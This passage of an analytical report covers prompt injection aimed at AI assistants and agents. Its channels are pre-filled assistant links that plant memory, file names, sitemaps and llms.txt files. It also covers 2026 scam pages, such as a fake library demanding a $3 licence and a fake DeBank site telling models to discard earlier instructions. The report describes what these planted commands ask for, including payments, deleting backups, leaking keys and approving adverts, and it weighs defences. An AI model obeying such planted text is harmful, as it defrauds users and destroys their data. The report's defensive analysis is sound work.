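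Microsoft (2026) found companies using such buttons to ask for a summary and also to tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, often for future conversations too. Many assistants now have a memory, which stores facts about the user between conversations. If the assistant saves the instruction there, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten clicking the button. Some prompts tried to store whole passages of marketing copy.

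Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security software. The researchers traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to get cited in AI answers.

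This count covers attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the line. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. The number of companies is probably too low, because the count comes from email traffic, which leaves out buttons on web pages that nobody emailed. Microsoft also sells the security product that the report's search queries are for, but anyone can inspect a link of this kind without it.

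An assistant comes across a file name while doing something else, so it has at least some chance of recognising an instruction there as data. A prompt in a link, however, arrives as the user's own message. Even a model that perfectly separated its user's messages from outside data would follow the prompt, because the stranger's words are in the user's message. A link also has room for whole paragraphs, which the assistant decodes into ordinary sentences.

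Nothing happens unless the user clicks the button. Hovering over it shows the address, and the prompt may appear on the screen before it runs. Microsoft describes the prompt both as filling the input box and as running automatically, so it is unclear whether the user has a chance to read and delete it before it is sent.

### Taking the text out of the name

The simplest remedy for uploads is to rename them. When a customer adds a photo to a review of the kettle, the shop's software can store it under a random string, so no converter or folder listing can pass on the customer's wording. Some sites also keep the original name to show beside a download link, which brings the text back. Replacing spaces with hyphens and removing punctuation isn't enough, because models understood the hyphenated text in the tests by Koide and colleagues.

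Renaming images can make them harder to find through search. Google advises site owners to give images short, descriptive file names, which help it a little in working out what a picture shows. The shop can avoid most of this effect by keeping descriptive names for its own product photos and renaming only what strangers upload.

A coding agent can't rename everything, because files refer to one another by name and the names tell the model what each file is for. Some other agents can work with identifiers instead of file names. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an agent that sorts a user's downloads folder, and assumes that an attacker controls some of the files, including their names. If the model can run any command, one malicious file can redirect the whole job. Restricting the model to a plan made in advance only partly helps, because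 a plan that allows finding and moving files could still let the agent copy private ones to a public drive.

The paper's better design gives each file to a separate copy of the model, which can return only an answer from a limited set, such as "invoice" or "photo". Ordinary software then moves the files. A file with a malicious name can still end up in the wrong folder, but the name can't affect any other file. The same approach would suit an assistant that handles attachments, though it would make the assistant less flexible. It would not suit a request to pick the most relevant-looking of 30 documents, because that requires comparing their names.

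Where names must stay, the software can mark them as data. Koide and colleagues put web content between markers that an attacker can't predict, told the model to treat everything inside as evidence and never as instructions, and split each address into its parts so that the true domain stood out. They also gave the model a list of the brands' genuine domains and checked the format of its answers. With all these measures, the highest attack success rate for text in addresses fell from 33.5% to 8%.

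For text in the page itself, the defence cut the rate for GPT-5 to 0.3%, but the rate for Llama 4 was still 61.7%. It also led Gemma 3 to wrongly report phishing on 25.2% of 250 legitimate websites, up from 6.5% with a simple prompt. How much marking reduces the risk therefore depends on the model, but renaming a file removes the writer's words for every model.

None of these remedies would stop a pre-filled prompt, because the assistant receives it as a message from the user. Microsoft lists the separation of user instructions from outside content among Copilot's safeguards, but a prompt in a link arrives as a user instruction. An assistant could instead show the text and wait for the user to send it, and refuse to save anything to memory from a message pre-filled by a link. Microsoft recommends that users check where such a button leads before clicking it and delete any saved memories they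 don't recognise.

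## Sitemaps, robots.txt and llms.txt

Sitemaps, robots.txt and llms.txt each cover all or much of a site, and ordinary visitors have no reason to open them. Anyone who can edit these files can change which pages a crawler visits or add text for a model to read. A single sitemap can list 50,000 web addresses, and the words in an address can reach a model that never opens the page.

### What fits in a sitemap

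A sitemap is usually an XML file, in which labels called tags mark each piece of data. *Sitemaps XML format*, the format's documentation, requires only an opening tag that names the standard and an entry for each page with its address. The address must be shorter than 2,048 characters. An entry can also give the date the page last changed, how often it changes, and its priority relative to the site's other pages, from 0.0 to 1.0. Of these fields, only the address is meant to contain words that the site chooses.

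Google's extensions for images, videos and news add fields that take ordinary text, but Google has dropped many of them.

| Part of the sitemap | Fields that take words | Status at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Image extension | Caption, title, location, licence | No effect since August 2022 |
| Video extension | Title, description, uploader's name, tags | Supported |
| Video extension | Category, TV show details and others | Removed |
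| News extension | Publication name, headline | Supported |
| News extension | Genres, keywords, stock tickers | Removed |
| Comments and self-defined tags | Anything | Outside Google's extensions |

Google (2022) announced the end of the image tags, and its documentation for image sitemaps now lists all four as removed. Google told site owners that they could leave the old tags in place without drawbacks, so many sitemaps may still contain captions that Google ignores but that a program reading the whole file would receive.

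The video extension has the most room for text. Google's *Video sitemaps and alternatives* allows a description of up to 2,048 characters (roughly 340 English words), an uploader's name of up to 255 characters, and up to 32 short tags per video. The description must match the one on the page, though not word for word. A defender can compare the two, because a planted instruction would normally have no counterpart on the page.

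News sitemaps have less room for hidden text and change faster. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google News Stopped Supporting Stock Tickers & Genre?* reported that Google had dropped the extra fields, and Google's *News sitemaps* now lists only the publication's name and language, the date and the headline. It also tells publishers to include only articles from the last two days, so a planted headline should soon drop out of the sitemap.

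The format also lets anyone define their own tags, and XML allows comments, which programs normally skip. A sitemap can instead be a plain text file with one address per line. The file should contain nothing else, but the owner could still type a sentence into it.

### Programs that read the file and programs that only take addresses

A search engine's software scans a sitemap for the tags it supports, extracts the addresses and dates, and ignores the rest. Common Crawl also uses sitemaps to find pages, and neither it nor a search engine needs a language model to read them.

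Tools that build a chatbot for a company's website often start from the sitemap too. The owner enters the sitemap's address, and the tool extracts the page addresses, fetches the pages and stores their text for the chatbot to search. The extraction step typically leaves little room for a hidden message. For example, Ultimate Sitemap Parser, a software library for reading sitemaps, goes through a plain-text sitemap line by line, keeps anything that looks like a web address and ignores everything else, according to its *Supported Formats Reference*.

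This protects the chatbot from sentences in the sitemap but not from words in the addresses, which the tool may store so that the chatbot can cite its sources. The pages themselves are the larger risk. The kettle shop's website software might automatically add every marketplace seller's page to the sitemap. An owner who gave that sitemap to a chatbot builder would then also give the chatbot text by all those sellers, without choosing each page.

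An assistant or agent can also open the sitemap as if it were a page. For example, an agent asked which kettles a shop sells might use the sitemap to find the products quickly. The model would then receive whatever text the converter kept. Writesonic and RESONEO put their markers in ordinary pages, so their results don't show what any assistant's converter does with XML. A simple converter that strips the tags should keep video descriptions and headlines but drop the comments.

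Jeremy Howard, co-founder of Answer.AI, proposed llms.txt in September 2024 as a short guide to a site for models to read. It is a Markdown file with a title, a one-paragraph summary, and lists of links with a note on each. A program that extracted only the links, as it does with a sitemap, would lose the summary and notes that Howard wanted models to have.

### Steering the crawl

The size limits barely restrict anyone who wants to use a sitemap to steer crawlers. One sitemap can list 50,000 pages in up to 50 MB of uncompressed text. A site with more pages can publish an index file that lists up to 50,000 sitemaps:

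50,000 sitemaps × 50,000 pages = 2.5 billion addresses

That is about twice as many as Khodayari and colleagues searched in their study, so the format would let the kettle shop list a huge number of generated pages praising its kettle.

By default, a sitemap may list only pages on its own host, in its own folder or below. A person who can edit only the shop's catalogue folder can't use a sitemap there to list pages in the rest of the site. However, the site's robots.txt file can point to a sitemap on another host, which counts under the standard as proof that the owner trusts it. Changing one line in robots.txt could therefore let somebody else decide which of the shop's pages are listed for crawlers.

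Search engines can also ignore information in a sitemap. Google's *Build and submit a sitemap* describes submitting one as only a hint, which does not guarantee that Google will download the sitemap or crawl the pages. Google ignores the priority and change frequency listed for a page. It uses the date of the last change only if that date is consistently and verifiably accurate, for example when compared with the page. A site owner therefore can't influence Google by marking every page as high priority, and can't rely on false dates to bring its crawler back sooner. Other companies' crawlers may follow different policies.

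GPTBot requested the address in Monperrus's hidden text within three days, but he had placed it in a page, not a sitemap. None of the studies described here documents anyone using a sitemap to push a large volume of pages at AI crawlers. Finding many generated pages in a dataset wouldn't prove it, because a crawler could have reached them through ordinary links. A researcher would need server logs showing that the crawler requested the sitemap and then visited pages whose addresses appeared nowhere else.

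### Ten XML files with 280 instructions

The web count's 284 instructions in site-level files came from 13 sites, or 0.6% of the affected hosts. Its 280 instructions in XML files came from ten pages, each on a different host. Khodayari and colleagues do not say that these two groups overlap, but the groups are almost certainly the same cases, since sitemaps are XML files and the totals differ by only four.

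The ten files contain an average of

280 ÷ 10 = 28 instructions each

If the groups overlap, the three other sites account for only the remaining four cases. Software usually generates this kind of file, so somebody probably put a line into a template or a database field that the software repeated for each entry, rather than typing the same kind of message 28 times by hand. The study does not describe the individual files, so one may hold most of the cases and others only one.

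The 284 instructions are weak evidence of an established practice because they reflect the decisions of at most 13 site operators, or fewer if one person runs several of the sites. Even if all 13 hosts came from Common Crawl, they would be about one in 1.9 million of the hosts that the researchers searched. One more operator with a similar template could raise the total by a tenth, and one who cleaned up a database could lower it by as much. The number of hosts is therefore more reliable than the number of instructions for comparing site-level files with other channels.

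The repetition also adds less exposure than it seems to, because a program that extracts only addresses misses all 28 instructions and a model that reads the whole file receives them together. Reading the same instruction 28 times might make a model more likely to follow it, but the summary trials used only one page for each distinct instruction, so they didn't test this.

The true number of such files is probably higher, because the archive has cut files off at 5 MiB since March 2025 (Common Crawl, *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive*, 2026). A sitemap can be ten times that size, so the crawl would miss an instruction late in a large one. Calculating a rate per sitemap would also require the number of sitemaps among the 1.2 billion addresses.

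### What 584,107 llms.txt files contain

Common Crawl's own analysis avoids that last problem because its staff requested the files themselves. In July 2026 they requested /llms.txt from a random sample of hosts that their crawler had recently fetched successfully, more than five million addresses in all. They also requested a longer variant, llms-full.txt, from a smaller sample, and included sites already known to have either file. Most requests (69.8%) returned a "not found" response. After they removed empty files, 584,107 text files remained to analyse.

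They searched these files for telltale phrases and sorted the matches into three grades of severity.

| Grade | Files | Share of all files | Typical wording, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild steering | 3,793 | 0.65% | Concentrate on these pages |
| Promotional | 102 | 0.017% | Always recommend our product; leave out competitors |
| Severe | 10 | 0.0017% | Discard earlier instructions |

Howard designed llms.txt to direct models to the pages that matter, so mild steering, such as asking a model to concentrate on certain pages, is close to the file's purpose and hardly an attack. The kettle shop would fall into the promotional grade if it asked assistants to recommend its kettle above all others.

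Promotional wording appeared in 102 of 584,107 files, or about 175 per million. It seems far more common here than on the web in general, where Khodayari and colleagues found instructions about reputation on fewer than six of every million hosts. The true difference could be much smaller than the factor of 30 these figures suggest, because their study searched for specific phrases, and a shop can promote itself to a model without using them. People also have more reason to address a model in a file made for models.

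Common Crawl's staff read all ten severe files and judged four to be genuine. One was a clearly labeled trap set by a bug-bounty researcher, who looks for security flaws in return for rewards. Another contained instructions to play a catgirl, and a third was a joke about contaminating crawlers' logs. The fourth, on a personal site, contained instructions to behave like a dog and to fetch a second file from the same site before continuing. The instruction to fetch a file makes it the most serious of the four, because an agent that obeyed would load more text that the site's owner controls.

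The other six were false alarms. Two came from an engineer's blog about language models and one from a programming library's documentation, both of which quoted the special markers that separate the parts of a model's input. The remaining three contained the words "you are now" in an ordinary page description.

Six errors in ten matter a lot at this scale. Common Crawl reports reading every severe file but reports no such check for the 102 promotional ones, so that number may also be too high. Its staff had similar trouble with a list of gambling phrases. The word "slot" matched appointment slots, a football manager and a Danish castle, and refining the list cut the share of files flagged from 2.02% to 0.96%. But the list used to find hidden attacks has the same blind spots as the one used for the web count, so there could be many more attacks than four.

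The four genuine cases in 584,107 files amount to about 7 per million, close to the 8 per million pages in the broader count. This similarity is weak evidence that the rates agree, because the two counts used different phrase lists and one measured files while the other measured pages. With only four cases, the true rate could also easily be anywhere from 2 to 18 per million.

### One template on 241,000 sites

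Common Crawl traced 68.27% of these files to templates, and the website builder Wix alone accounts for 41.34%, or about 241,000 files. Nearly all Wix files include a line that points AI agents to a service they can call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. This line is also an instruction to machines, and it is much more common than anything in the table. It evidently didn't count as steering under the phrase list, since the total for that grade is only 3,793.

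The Wix line seems harmless and may save agents work, but it shows how much depends on a few software companies. A template probably repeated one message within each site in the ten XML files, while in llms.txt a template repeats one message across hundreds of thousands of sites, many of whose owners may not know the file exists. An attacker who changed the template of a popular builder or plugin would reach more sites than thousands of people editing their own files.

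Other findings suggest few owners proofread the files. About 1.43% contain traces of a chat session, most often an unfilled placeholder for the company's name, and 287 contain the citation markers ChatGPT leaves in answers copied from the browser. An owner who overlooked a placeholder would probably overlook a planted sentence.

Templates also show how narrow the promotional category is. When a domain has no website yet, the domain seller GoDaddy publishes a short llms.txt file that advertises the domain for sale. Common Crawl describes these files as sales pitches aimed at language models. There are more than 14,000 of them, 2.54% of the total, but the promotional grade contains only 102 files, so the phrase list must have missed nearly all of them.

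The 73,136 llms.txt files from All in One SEO, a WordPress plugin that helps sites appear in search results, have no summaries but a median of 138 links. They are effectively second sitemaps, and a model would have to process about 8,800 tokens (word fragments) to read one. A crawler could use such a file to find pages, but Common Crawl's analysis covers only the files' contents, so it can't show whether any crawler did.

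### Access rules in the wrong file

Site owners confuse llms.txt with robots.txt, which has a similar name. The rules in robots.txt are short lines in a fixed format, and the owner can add comments after a hash sign. Programs that apply the rules skip the comments, so a message in a comment would reach a model only if an assistant opened the file as text.

Common Crawl found that 136,578 successful requests for llms.txt or its longer variant returned the site's robots.txt instead. An assistant that requests llms.txt from one of these sites would receive the access rules and any comments in that file. Common Crawl excluded these responses from its analysis of 584,107 files, so its phrase search did not cover them.

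The opposite mistake is also common, with 6.59% of the files containing usage rules that the llms.txt proposal doesn't provide for, such as rate limits, copyright notices and citation requirements. In 32 files, the rules refuse access to CCBot, Common Crawl's own crawler. On 17 August 2026, Common Crawl's staff compared these refusals with the sites' robots.txt files. They could check 31 of the robots.txt files, and none blocked CCBot from the whole site, although 11 excluded it from a few folders.

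One company's llms.txt listed CCBot as blocked "as of June 2026", while its robots.txt allowed every crawler. The owner thinks CCBot is blocked, and an assistant that used llms.txt to answer a question about the site's policy would repeat the error. Nobody planted this false claim, but a planted one would reach the model in the same way.

### Who requests the files

*We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) examined 137,210 domains that use traffic analysis software from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. About 38,000 domains (28%) had an llms.txt file, and 97% of these files received no requests in May 2026. The other 1,100 or so received about 22,000 requests in total.

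| Source of the requests | Requests in May 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents and services built for them | 2,302 | 10.5% |
| AI training crawlers | 1,179 | 5.3% |
| AI assistants answering a user | 559 | 2.5% |
| AI search crawlers | 233 | 1.1% |
| Tools and researchers that study llms.txt or AI readiness | 2,656 | 12.1% |
| Search marketing audits | 4,776 | 21.7% |
| Other bots | 9,340 | 42.5% |
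| People | 930 | 4.2% |

The title's claim that 97% of llms.txt files are never read rests on one month of data, and a file that nobody requested in May may have been requested in April. Ahrefs' customers also know more about search marketing than most site owners, so the 28% is too high for the web as a whole, as Linehan acknowledges. About half of the search marketing audits came from Ahrefs' own crawlers.

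The rows for AI systems suggest where planted text would do the most harm. The assistants that answer users' questions, which most of the tests so far examined, made only 559 requests across 38,000 files. Agents made four times as many, and one of the most active was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a programmer's computer. This fits a remark by Google's John Mueller, quoted by Linehan, that llms.txt is a "temporary crutch" for coding tools that read software documentation. A successful planted instruction in a popular library's documentation would therefore reach fewer systems than one on an ordinary page, but those systems could do more damage.

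Linehan also found no requests from AI bots for llms.txt files that didn't exist. She concludes that AI systems request the file only when a link, an index or a user points them to it. AI systems would probably not read a planted file on an obscure site unless the attacker also supplied a link.

The largest research crawler in Linehan's data used the name "prompt-injection-survey". She treats this as a sign that potential attackers are already examining llms.txt, but the name fits a security researcher at least as well. An attacker would gain little from reading thousands of other people's files and would have no reason to announce the purpose of the visit.

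Her figures can be combined with Common Crawl's, on the assumption that severe instructions are equally common in both groups of sites. The four kinds of AI system made 4,273 requests in May, and four files in 584,107 had a genuine severe instruction:

4,273 × 4 ÷ 584,107 ≈ 0.03

On average, these systems would have met one such instruction about every three years. The estimate is probably too low, because coding agents prefer technical sites and all four authors seem to have been technical. It also doesn't cover an attacker who sends a chosen victim's agent to a prepared file.

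Two smaller datasets also show little interest in llms.txt from AI companies. Complete SEO's *Are AI bots actually reading llms.txt files?* collected visits from 6,455 sites that used its plugin for creating the file. No bot requested llms.txt on as many as one in ten of the sites it crawled, and the bots that fetch pages for a user hardly ever requested it. OpenAI's GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot were the most likely to request the file. ClaudeBot and Meta's crawler had seemed to lead until Complete SEO excluded requests for sitemaps, which sharply reduced their counts.

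That correction is also evidence that both crawlers request sitemaps, apparently more often than llms.txt. Complete SEO gives no separate total for sitemaps, so the size of the difference is unclear.

The figures for robots.txt are clearer, although they come from one site. *Google, Anthropic and OpenAI crawlers fetched dejan.ai's robots.txt 1,150 times*, a video from the marketing company Dejan, compares requests for three of the company's own files. The crawlers requested robots.txt 1,150 times, a bundle containing the site's full text 23 times, and llms.txt only four times. None of the four llms.txt requests came from OpenAI. The video's title gives the period as 30 days and its transcript as 20, but the ratio of robots.txt to llms.txt requests is nearly 300 to one either way.

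The file that AI crawlers request most is one they can process by fixed rules, without a model. They rarely request llms.txt, which is written for models. This could change without any AI company announcing it. In a July experiment, Common Crawl requested llms.txt from millions of hosts, whether or not a link pointed to it, and published the results as a dataset that anyone can download. An llms.txt file that no AI bot visited in May could therefore already be in a collection that developers use for training.

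### Protecting site-level files

A system that needs only addresses from a sitemap should extract them with a parser, check that they belong to the expected site, and pass nothing else to a model. This removes text in comments, old image captions and invented tags without affecting the user. The addresses and the pages they lead to can still contain hidden text, so the owner of a site chatbot should also exclude sections where strangers can post from what the chatbot reads.

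The same approach works badly for llms.txt because the prose is the useful part. Linehan recommends that site owners treat the file like program code by recording every change, letting only a few people edit it, and setting an alert for edits by anyone else. She also advises them to include only plain links and descriptions, link only to resources they control, and review anything a platform adds automatically. That review matters most for the 68% of files that come from templates, since their owners didn't write the text and may never have looked at it.

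## Scams that used structured data and page metadata

Site owners wrote most of the hidden text described so far, and most of it was protest, jokes or advertising. Between March and July 2026, three web security companies published reports on pages whose writers apparently wanted money. Some of these pages had instructions in their JSON-LD or metadata.

### A three-dollar licence for a fake library

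A coding agent that runs into an error in a library, a ready-made package of code, may search the web for a fix. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as the documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2. The scam targeted developers whose agents could browse the web and make payments, and it had four steps.

1. The writer filled the page's HTML with search terms so that it would rank for questions about installing packages and fixing errors. According to SC Media, the terms included "API Reference" and "Fix FatalError".
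2. The page's JSON-LD described a software product with an offer, the field where an honest shop puts its price. The offer claimed that a $3 developer licence was necessary to clear an error about a missing key, and gave a link to the payment company Stripe. A block of text positioned far off the screen repeated the message.
3. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet address.
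4. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page generated a fake key and displayed it, so the agent might well have reported that it had solved the problem.

This text presents the payment as part of the user's task, which makes the scam harder for an agent to recognise than the instructions in the web count, nearly all of which tell the model to abandon its task. The scam also didn't depend on AI, because the visible page offered human developers the same fake key at the same price.

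Zscaler tested the page on its own agent, which could browse and make simulated payments. The agent's instructions told it to operate independently and choose its own tools, and it had no spending limit. Zscaler ran the agent with 26 models, and four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't say how often it ran each model, so it may have tested the other 22 only once each. It also doesn't say whether the agent received the JSON-LD, the off-screen text or both.

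The company sees "measurable real-world impact" in these results, but the test took place in a sandbox, with an agent that few people would set up for real purchases. Even with such agents, the scam would earn little. To collect $3,000, the scammer needs 1,000 payments. If agents paid as often as the models in the test did, that would take

1,000 ÷ (4/26) = 6,500 visits

from agents that can spend money without asking anybody. The price may be low so that an agent, or a person approving its purchases, doesn't hesitate.

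Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten code repositories that link to similar sites. The repositories' names describe tools for booking restaurant tables, applying for visas, watching for new trainers and trading digital assets. Users would expect an agent to spend money on these tasks, so a request for payment would look normal.

### A fake DeBank

The other campaign in Zscaler's report targeted people looking for DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. It used a site with DeBank's name but the ending .auction. The agent needed no special powers, since it only had to recommend the wrong link.

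The title and description contained many search terms for DeBank, and the link-preview fields presented the address as an official DeBank page. The JSON-LD described a finance application called DeBank and named the real company's domain as its publisher. These fields contained false information but no commands.

The commands, hidden in a block near the bottom of the page, told models to ignore their earlier instructions, treat the site as DeBank's verified home, and rank it first for several searches, including one about whether DeBank is safe. They also told models to avoid the word "auction", the part of the address most likely to reveal that the site was fake.

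Zscaler asked the same 26 models which of several web addresses people could trust for DeBank, and gave them the pages' contents directly.

| What the model received | Models that trusted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the genuine one | None |
| The fake site and other sources, without the genuine address | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The report describes this as two failures in 26 models. But each of the three tests produced at most one failure, so if every model took part in all three, the rate was 2 in 78 judgements, or 2.6%. The failures also don't follow a pattern. GPT-5.4 trusted the fake site when it had other sources but not when it had none, which suggests chance as much as weakness. The first row shows a clearer result, since the genuine page was enough to protect every model.

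### Search ranking and the hidden block

Both scams needed a search to bring the agent to the page, but they faced different competition. Nobody else has much reason to publish documentation for a library that the scammer invented. One of the ten repositories has the same name as the library, so a developer who tried that code would have a reason to search for that name. Zscaler's screenshot of search results shows the scam site at the top. The fake DeBank site had to compete with the real DeBank, a well-known service, in searches for its name. Zscaler shows how the scammer tried to rank for those searches but gives no evidence that the site did rank.

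Ranking well in search results also wouldn't be enough for the fake DeBank site. An assistant that searches for DeBank will normally find the real site too, and the test suggests that no model falls for the fake when it sees both. The attack needs a search that returns the fake site but not the real one.

If ChatGPT listed the fake site without opening it, the model would probably receive the false title but not the commands near the bottom of the page.

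### Do models trust structured data?

Zscaler suggests that the scammers chose JSON-LD because AI agents may treat structured fields as more reliable than ordinary page text, though it notes that this varies between systems and offers no measurements. The idea is reasonable, since JSON-LD explicitly labels a product and its $3 price, while a model has to interpret a paragraph to identify them. However, the markup can only have this effect if the system passes it to the model.

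Most of the evidence suggests that JSON-LD on scam pages doesn't reach consumer assistants. In the marker tests described earlier, assistants that opened a page usually received text hidden by styling but not JSON-LD. The off-screen block on the fake library page would therefore probably have influenced these assistants more than its JSON-LD.

Using two channels still costs the scammer almost nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hidden body text survives conversion 90% of the time and JSON-LD 5% of the time, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them gets through is

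1 − (0.10 × 0.95) = 0.905

so the JSON-LD adds half a percentage point. It adds far more against an agent that reads the raw HTML, where both would arrive.

Even there, the evidence that models trust these fields is mixed. When Verma and Yadav gave models the complete HTML, instructions in the meta description worked far more often than those in script blocks, where JSON-LD normally sits. If models do favour fields that describe a page, they seem to favour the meta description more than script blocks.

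Using JSON-LD makes more sense if the scammers wrote it mainly for search engines and only secondarily for the model. Search engines read JSON-LD, and a page that claims to be a finance application published by DeBank may look more plausible in their records. No report measured whether the markup improved either site's search ranking. The scammers may also have copied the practice from search marketing, where adding JSON-LD is routine.

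### Forcepoint's ten pages

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report from the security company Forcepoint, describes ten pages the company found by searching for familiar phrases addressed to language models.

| Channel | What the text asked for | Who would lose | What the agent would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | A secret API key (a password for programs) | The agent's owner | Access to the key and a way to send it |
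| Text removed from display | A refusal on copyright grounds, or a poem about corn | The reader | To answer questions |
| Comment | A visit to an administration page, as a supposed security check | A user who is logged in there | To browse with the user's login |
| One-pixel, nearly transparent text | Sending the user to the site | The reader | To answer questions |
| Text removed from display, in the footer | Credit for the author, and the word "cows" repeated | The reader | To answer questions |
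| Visible text | Deletion of what seems to be a backup folder | The computer's owner | To run commands |
| Comment | A $5,000 payment through PayPal | The user | To pay |
| Paragraph hidden from sighted visitors | A changed answer | The reader | To answer questions |
| Comment | A generic refusal | The reader | To answer questions |
| Page metadata | A payment through a Stripe donation link | The user | To pay |

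Five of the ten could at worst spoil an answer, and only two were meant to move money. None used JSON-LD.

The PayPal text included a link, an amount and the buttons to press. Sewani takes this detail as proof that the text was an attack ready for use, and thinks the writer chose PayPal because a model might distrust an unknown site. A simpler explanation is that many people use PayPal to receive money. The text also makes a poor scam, because a $5,000 transfer is much more likely than a $3 one to make a user or a bank suspicious, and the link identifies the recipient's account. The text may be a serious attempt by somebody careless, or a joke.

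According to Sewani, the text was also in a comment, and comments reached none of the assistants in Writesonic's test. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists the same site but classes the text as hidden by styling, which would have given it a much better chance of reaching an assistant. An agent with a payment tool may read pages differently from a consumer assistant, so neither classification is enough to predict what would happen.

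The Stripe text was in two invented metadata tags, one stating a purpose and the other giving the payment link. Their names imitated the tags that social networks read for link previews. A program that parses metadata looks for tag names it knows, and nobody else uses these, so only a model that received the HTML as text would be likely to notice them. Sewani argues instead that an agent which parses metadata would treat such tags as authoritative. He calls the page a donation scam, but his report doesn't show that the money would go to anyone other than the site's owner. Asking visiting bots for donations is bad behavior if an agent pays without its user's consent, but it is different from impersonating DeBank.

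Other cases look even less like crime. The instruction about the API key mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle. The comment that demands a refusal is labelled "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label was meant to mislead anyone who inspects the code, but the comment may really be a joke.

### Unit 42 and the advert checker

A Unit 42 report published in March 2026 describes a page that is harder to explain as a joke. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also contained 24 attempts to tell an AI system that a compliance team had already approved the advert. The page targeted the software that checks adverts for a platform, and then the people who would see the advert and buy. The attack required only that the software could approve adverts.

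The writer repeated one message in many forms, including text hidden by styling, text in attributes, text that a script assembled after the page loaded, and versions in several languages, so the attack could work if a checker missed just one. Unit 42 had first reported the page in December 2025 and believes that nobody had documented a real attack on an AI advert checker before. It knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a checker in use.

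The report lists twelve more cases.

| Case | Channel | Who would lose | What the system would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a betting site | Visible footer | People looking for the real site | To recommend a site |
| Sales page for a paid plan | JavaScript file | The user | To open a page and start a login |
| Site with 3D models, asking for a donation | Page metadata | The user | To pay |
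| Running shoes for $45 | Off-screen text | The user | To pay |
| The $5,000 PayPal transfer, on two sites | Text removed from display | The user | To pay |
| Deletion commands, on two sites | Text removed from display | The system's owner | To run commands or reach a database |
| Request for a company's contact details | Visible footer | The company | Access to company data |
| Praise for a job candidate | Transparent, off-screen text | The employer | To screen candidates |
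| Nonsense or endless output, on two sites | Text hidden by styling | The reader | To answer questions |
| Only positive reviews of a spa | Tiny text in the background's colour | The reader | To answer questions |

The metadata case closely resembles the Stripe page in Sewani's report, and again the recipient may simply be the site's owner. The running-shoe text was more aggressive, presenting the purchase as a test that the agent would fail unless it bought the shoes at once.

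Unit 42 rates severity by the attacker's intent, because it has little information on which instructions work. A one-line instruction for a model to delete its database therefore counts as critical, while a convincing fake shop counts only as high. The ratings are useful for deciding what an agent should never be able to do, but they don't measure how dangerous a particular page is.

The shares in the report need similar care. Pointless output makes up 28.6% of the aims Unit 42 recorded, data destruction 14.2%, and getting past AI moderation 9.5%. The report gives percentages without totals. If the moderation category consisted only of the 24 attempts on the advert page, the whole collection would contain about

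24 ÷ 0.095 ≈ 250 instructions

and one page would account for nearly a tenth of it. That is a guess, but it shows how far a single busy page could move the percentages.

Visible text was the most common place in Unit 42's collection, at 37.8%, while most cases in the web count were in headers, code and metadata. The two collections came from different sources, and Unit 42's main categories include neither headers nor structured data.

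Unit 42's own page opens with a visible note asking AI agents to treat the article as educational and not to follow the commands it describes. A poorly designed detector could flag the note as an attack.

### Does repeated wording mean organised attackers?

Sewani concludes that the same templates on several domains "suggest organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". He thinks one of the ten texts may be a probe that somebody spread widely to learn which AI systems are vulnerable before sending something worse. The report doesn't name the other sites with that text or show any follow-up attack, so readers can't check either part of this theory.

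Repeated wording is weak evidence of a criminal toolkit, because copies can arise in very different ways. Khodayari and colleagues found one template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed phrase endlessly, on 1,018 hosts, almost exactly once on each. Another, which tells the model to send the user to a different site and then stop, appears 1,262 times on a single host. A shared software setting or a popular joke could produce the first pattern, and one owner using a page template could produce the second.

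Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers the Forcepoint and Google reports, says that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. This is the outlet's wording, though Google's post comes close to it, describing mostly individual site authors who seemed to be running experiments or pranks. Forcepoint's report makes no such statement and leans toward the opposite conclusion.

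Accounts and payments are better evidence of organisation because they are harder to copy than a sentence. Ten repositories on one GitHub account connect ten sites to one operator, including the running-shoe site in Unit 42's report. Two sites are similarly connected by a shared PayPal account. The advert page, whose code labels its hiding methods layer by layer, also looks like the work of a tool or a copied demonstration.

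At least one operator in 2026 built a series of scams aimed at AI agents. Zscaler treats that operator as a criminal, but the ten different stories with small prices could also have been a test of which ones agents believe. The working payment links make a harmless experiment less likely. Nothing in the reports connects this operator with the others.

Readers also can't add the three lists together, because they overlap. Unit 42 and Zscaler both list the shoe site, and Unit 42 and Sewani both list one of the PayPal sites. Khodayari and colleagues did not list payment fraud among the purposes they identified, which suggests that such pages were very rare in late 2025, at least in wording that their search could find.

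### Evidence of losses

None of the three companies documents a person or business that lost money, or a real agent that obeyed one of these pages. When Sewani writes that every case ends with an action in the real world, he is describing how such an attack would run, and he reports no agent that completed one. The only payments in the reports were simulated in Zscaler's sandbox.

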